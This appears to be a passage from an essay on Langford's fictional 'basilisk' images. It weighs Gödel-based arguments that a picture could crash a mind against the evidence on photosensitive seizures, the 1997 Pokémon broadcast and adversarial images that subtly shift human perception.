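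His example of a harmless contradiction in the 2016 paper is a colleague who once said that 91 is prime and then said that it isn't. In classical logic, anything follows from these two statements, including that 4 is prime. Nobody would expect the colleague to believe that, or even call him inconsistent decades later. People may reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement, or they may never bring the two beliefs together. Either way, the contradiction doesn't spread or stop the person from thinking.

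People also revise their rules. Lucas considers the logician Hartley Rogers's proposal for a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas objects that if the machine makes these changes by definite rules, those rules are part of a larger system with its own Gödel sentence. He is right that changing one's mind doesn't prove one isn't a computer. But someone who may withdraw any belief has no settled list of theorems, and their beliefs might change before anyone could work out the Gödel sentence for them.

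A search for a proof that doesn't exist is endless only if the searcher never gives up, and a person will eventually get tired, bored or hungry, and can resume the search later. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a person's lifetime output is finite, so a program could in principle reproduce all of it. Lucas answered that what matters is what a living person could still do. His answer may be fair for idealised minds, but Langford's victims are ordinary people with limited patience.

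Even if someone's reasoning did hang, they would keep breathing, as people do when they are asleep or unconscious. Fraser and colleagues leave the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as the heartbeat, out of their model because it works independently of conscious experience. Cherniak's coma is therefore a more plausible result of a failed computation than Langford's sudden deaths. When Langford compares the damage to an operating system crash, he assumes that the process that recognises the picture can stop the processes that keep the body alive. That might be true of some brain because of how it is wired, but Gödel's and Turing's theorems give no reason to expect it.

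### A question that Harry gets wrong

Berryman could make a better argument from a 1951 lecture in which Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some mathematical problems can't be settled by any proof a human could conceive. Koellner proves a version of this in his framework. So if minds are machines, there are mathematical truths they can never prove. But Gödel was considering idealised mathematicians who never contradict themselves, not ordinary people like the school caretaker among Berryman's victims.

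Charlesworth sought a similar result for people who make mistakes. He codes questions and answers as whole numbers and treats a person as a function from each question's number to the number of that person's first answer. Only the first answer counts, as with a move in chess. The person can be wrong about nearly everything, or give no answer at all.

Asking whether a given statement is true wouldn't work, because someone who said "true" every time would be right about every true statement. Charlesworth instead makes the person choose between two opposite statements about the same program, that it halts and that it doesn't. He proves that at least one of the following holds for any such person:

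- No program can accurately reproduce the person's answers.
- There is a particular program for which the person cannot choose the true statement.

The proof is by contradiction. If a program could reproduce the person's answers, and the person always chose correctly, that program would solve the halting problem.

Harry, the best mathematician in Langford's classroom, can show how the troublesome question arises. Suppose that his behaviour is computable:

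1. A programmer writes S, which gives the first answer Harry would give to any question.
2. The programmer uses S to build another program, D, on the pattern of the halting proof. D looks up Harry's answer to the question "Does D halt?" and does the opposite. If he never answers, D waits forever.
3. Someone asks Harry whether D halts.

Either answer Harry gives is wrong. If he says nothing, D never halts, and he has failed to choose the true statement. If he does answer, he can then work out that he was wrong, because he knows what D will do with his answer. His friend Jonathan may answer correctly the first time, since D contains a copy of Harry and not of Jonathan.

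Charlesworth calls this a "blind spot" and concludes that people could never fully understand their own thinking. He uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's demanding standard, by which people really understand something only when they can express it as an algorithm. Harry might reasonably feel that he still mostly understands himself after one wrong answer about a program designed to contradict him. The question would also be enormous, since it includes a complete simulation of Harry, and he might give up before reaching the end.

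If no program can reproduce Harry's answers, perhaps because they depend on real randomness in his brain, the theorem doesn't guarantee that he has a blind spot. In that case, Berryman would also be wrong to call the mind deterministic.

The theorem is consistent with Harry falling silent because he has collapsed, but it gives no reason to expect this. He would satisfy it equally well by guessing wrong, declining to answer or falling asleep. Charlesworth's own examples include a rock, which has a blind spot because it never answers anything.

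## Can an image disable or mislead a real brain?

A picture could still harm people for reasons unrelated to logic. In a small number of people, flashing lights and certain patterns trigger epileptic seizures, which are bursts of abnormal brain activity. Doctors call this photosensitive epilepsy, or pattern-sensitive epilepsy when the trigger is a pattern such as stripes. The first report of pattern-sensitive seizures, in 1953, described a boy who had them when he gazed at striped curtains or his father's tie.

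### Seizures from light and stripes

*Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) puts the prevalence of these seizures at about 1 in 4,000 people, based on English studies from the 1990s. An earlier review, *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (Fisher, Harding and colleagues, 2005), gives 1 in 4,000 only for people aged 5 to 24, and about 1 in 10,000 overall. Many more people have an abnormal brain response when a doctor flashes a light at them, but no seizure. Estimates range from 0.3 to 8 per cent of the population, which is at least twelve times the 1 in 4,000 figure. The response is strongly hereditary, and if one identical twin has it, the other nearly always does too.

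A seizure of this kind seems to happen only when the picture excites a large enough area of the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes sight, and the nerve cells there fire in step. The area required varies from person to person. In photosensitive people the visual cortex is unusually excitable, and the processes that normally stop large numbers of cells from synchronising may be impaired. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* adds that the flicker and stripes that trigger seizures are rare in nature but common in modern cities.

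The details of how images trigger seizures remain unsettled. In 2017, Medical Xpress' *Why some images trigger seizures* reported a proposal that gamma oscillations, a repetitive brain rhythm that only some pictures produce, are key to the effect of still images. But *Altered cortical synchronization in photosensitive idiopathic generalized epilepsy* found that patients' responses to visual stimulation were stronger than healthy people's and less closely synchronised, which complicates any simple account of cells firing in step. Those measurements came from a single electrode, so they reveal little about how different parts of the brain interact.

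Some baboons, chickens and dogs also have the condition, as does a mutant fruit fly. Sunlight flashing off rippling leaves can make a susceptible baboon jerk so violently that it falls out of its tree. An unthinkable thought seems an unlikely cause of this reaction.

### The broadcast of December 1997

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included an explosion that filled the screen with rapid flashes. About 4.6 million households were watching, and 685 viewers, mostly children, went to hospital that evening. According to an official report cited in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024), more than 10 per cent of all viewers had symptoms such as headache or dizziness. More people sought medical help after news programmes showed the clip again.

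The 2005 review by Fisher and colleagues found that only 24 per cent of those who had a seizure had ever had one before. Associated Press' *New study follows up on 'Pokemon' seizures* (2004) reports that Akihisa Okumura and colleagues sent questionnaires to the doctors of 103 patients in one prefecture and got results for 91. In the five years after the broadcast, 25 of the 91 had at least one more convulsion. Twelve of these had already been diagnosed with epilepsy, and recordings of brain activity showed that ten of the other thirteen also had it.

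The proportion of victims who were photosensitive depends on who is counted. Snopes' *Pokeman Seizures* cites a *Southern Medical Journal* paper reporting that only a small fraction of 618 treated children were diagnosed with photosensitive epilepsy. But many children had gone to hospital with nausea or a headache. Doctors who examined 20 patients found an abnormal response to light or patterns in 12 of the 13 who had convulsed, but in only one of the seven who hadn't. Some of the milder complaints may have been a kind of mass hysteria. Reported seizures also sometimes go unconfirmed. *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* notes that nobody medically verified the seizures attributed to a promotional film for the London 2012 Olympics.

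None of these accounts of the *Pokémon* broadcast mentions a death. The 2022 review by Fisher and colleagues links two deaths to other screen content. A 14-year-old British boy died while playing a video game in 1992, and a television advertisement for instant noodles provoked several seizures in 1993, one of them fatal. The review also describes a patient whose heart slowed to 12 beats a minute during a routine test with flashing light. Langford's guess that trouble in the visual system could spread to the brain's "operating system" is therefore not absurd, although the evidence here is one patient with a known disorder.

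People have since used such images as weapons. In 2008 attackers posted flashing animations on a forum run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. In 2016 someone sent a flashing image and a threatening message to Kurt Eichenwald, a journalist known to have epilepsy, and he had a seizure. Both attacks were exploits in the strict sense. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send flashing content with intent to harm a person with epilepsy. In Langford's *comp.basilisk FAQ*, everybody is vulnerable, so putting any picture on a website requires a government licence, which is rarely granted.

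### Pictures that change what people see

A milder effect can last much longer. In 1965 the psychologist Celeste McCollough reported that people who had spent a few minutes looking at coloured stripes, one colour for vertical and another for horizontal, afterwards saw faint tints on black-and-white stripes, which varied with the stripes' direction. Later experimenters found traces of the McCollough effect up to three months after a single session. A pattern can evidently leave a lasting change in someone's vision, but the change is harmless in this case, and most people would never notice it unless they looked at the right stripes.

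Since 2018 researchers have also used computers to design pictures that sway people's judgement. The method comes from work on neural networks, programs that learn to classify pictures from labelled examples. An adversarial image is one altered, usually slightly, to make a vision system misjudge it. A network that recognises a photograph of an elephant may label the altered copy a clock, while a person still sees an elephant, with faint speckling.

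In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether image alterations that fool many neural networks at once also fool people. They showed 38 participants pictures for about a sixteenth of a second each, followed by a jumble of patterns to cut off further processing. Participants chose between two answers, such as cat or dog, or snake or spider. They made more mistakes when the alteration favoured the wrong answer than when the same alteration was added upside down, so the errors weren't simply due to a degraded picture. But a person with time to look would usually get the animal right.

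Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested people without rushing them. They made two copies of one picture, say of a vase, altering one so that a network would call it a cat and the other so that it would call it a truck. Participants then had to choose which copy looked more like a cat. Neither looked like one, and participants tended to feel that they were guessing, but they picked the "cat" copy reliably more than half the time. This slight bias held even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

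*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a much stronger effect. The researchers altered pictures using networks trained to resist adversarial alterations, then asked people to sort the pictures into nine categories of animal. These alterations often changed what people reported seeing, and could push them towards a category the researchers had picked beforehand. Alterations of the same size designed with ordinary networks had little effect. It is debatable whether this counts as deceiving anyone, since an alteration that makes a dog look like a bird to most people has presumably put something birdlike into the picture.

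Researchers have since become more ambitious, and less sure that networks are a good guide to people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images from the borders between a network's categories to reveal and manipulate differences between viewers. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) targets the activity of nerve cells in the higher visual areas instead of people's answers. Every picture changes the activity of those cells as part of normal vision, so this is less like Berryman's work than it sounds.

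The most recent result is a setback for designing such pictures without human help. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took every possible pair from four of the resistant networks and generated images that the two networks in each pair classified in sharply different ways. People largely agreed with one another about the images, but the individual networks mostly matched people's judgments no better than chance. This was a hard test, because when two networks disagree, at least one must also disagree with the viewer. Even so, it shows that a network's classification of a picture can be a poor guide to what people will see in it.

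### Could any of these be a Parrot?

The evidence best supports Berryman's theory on whether people can refuse the picture. Jordan and Vanderheiden calculate that someone who reacts to a video in 160 milliseconds, which is fast, may already have seen nine frames of it. Closing both eyes generally doesn't protect people from flashing lights, because bright light gets through the eyelids. Covering one eye helps more. Jordan and Vanderheiden also mention a report of one person who could have an abnormal response just from imagining flashes, which is close to Robbo's death in his cell. The FAQ is therefore roughly right that the optic nerves "can't help but accept" an image, though this is equally true of harmless images.

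There is much less evidence that one picture would work on nearly everyone. Millions of people watched the *Pokémon* episode, and the great majority had no seizure. Langford's own FAQ includes some variation between victims, since the basilisk B-756 is lethal only in its original or its mirror-image form, depending on which half of the victim's brain is dominant. The altered photographs do affect people in general, probably because human visual systems have so much in common, but they only shift answers about cats or birds. So far, images have severely affected only people with unusual brains.

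Even the severe effects rarely resemble the school caretaker's instant death. Most seizures end on their own, and many of the children in 1997 had recovered before their ambulances reached the hospital. The 2005 review by Fisher and colleagues found no evidence that stimulation by light or patterns makes people more likely to develop epilepsy later.

Known kinds of dangerous image can be identified without showing them to anyone. Broadcasters have had software that checks video for risky flashes and patterns since 2001, and TikTok screens what its users upload. The latest expert guidance, Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues' *Visually-provoked seizures* (2026), accepts either signal analysis or trained human inspectors. The strictest rule for websites bans everything that flashes more than three times a second, so checking for it takes hardly any analysis. But the limits in these rules came from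 experiments on people, so software can recognise images like those that have already caused trouble and might well miss a new kind of harmful image.

Those experiments were possible because the real effect develops gradually. A technician who flashes a light at a patient watches the recording of brain activity and stops if a seizure seems to be building up. In a British survey of such tests, 0.7 per cent led to a seizure of some kind and 0.04 per cent to a full convulsion. Langford's researchers could have worked this way with the Trembler, but not with the Parrot, which gives no warning.

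### Practice, drugs and right angles

In the version of the story printed by Lightspeed, the Trembler is a swirling, flickery black-and-white pattern like an Op Art painting. After some seconds it makes the children's hands and arms twitch. Harry, the borderline epileptic, goes rigid at once, falls over and bites his tongue. This is a recognisable description of pattern-sensitive seizures, except for how quickly the pattern affects healthy children.

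The children also get better at it with practice, which apparently saves Jonathan from the Parrot. Practice shouldn't help against a logical impossibility, but it might help against an overload, which depends on a threshold that can change. For example, many people with epilepsy find they are more likely to have a seizure when they are short of sleep, and several drugs make seizures triggered by light less likely.

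Berryman might answer that practice changes the mind's rules, as a new axiom changes a formal system, so the trained child is safe from the old picture but vulnerable to some other one. However, Jonathan practised on the Trembler and survived the Parrot, which he had never seen. A brain that had become harder to overload might well resist a whole family of patterns.

Medical practice doesn't support the teacher's idea of vaccination, though. Doctors advise photosensitive patients to avoid their triggers, wear dark glasses or take drugs, while the club deliberately seeks exposure. The teacher also thinks the flexibility of young minds helps them resist, but photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25. On that evidence, the elderly caretaker should have had a better chance than the children behind him.

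The basilisk in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) depends on an inborn flaw in the brain. His vampires are an extinct species that preyed on early humans. The SF Encyclopedia describes their "Crucifix Glitch", a neural defect that gives them epileptic seizures when they see lines crossing at right angles. The defect did them little harm until humans began to build, and then it wiped them out. The glitch exaggerates the real link between seizures and the stripes of modern cities.

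Watts can also explain why one pattern works on every victim, where Langford relies on Gödel. The vampires all inherited the same defect, and humans, who didn't, can look at a window frame safely. The scientists who bring the vampires back to life in the novel give them a drug that suppresses the seizures, and don't need to repair their logic.
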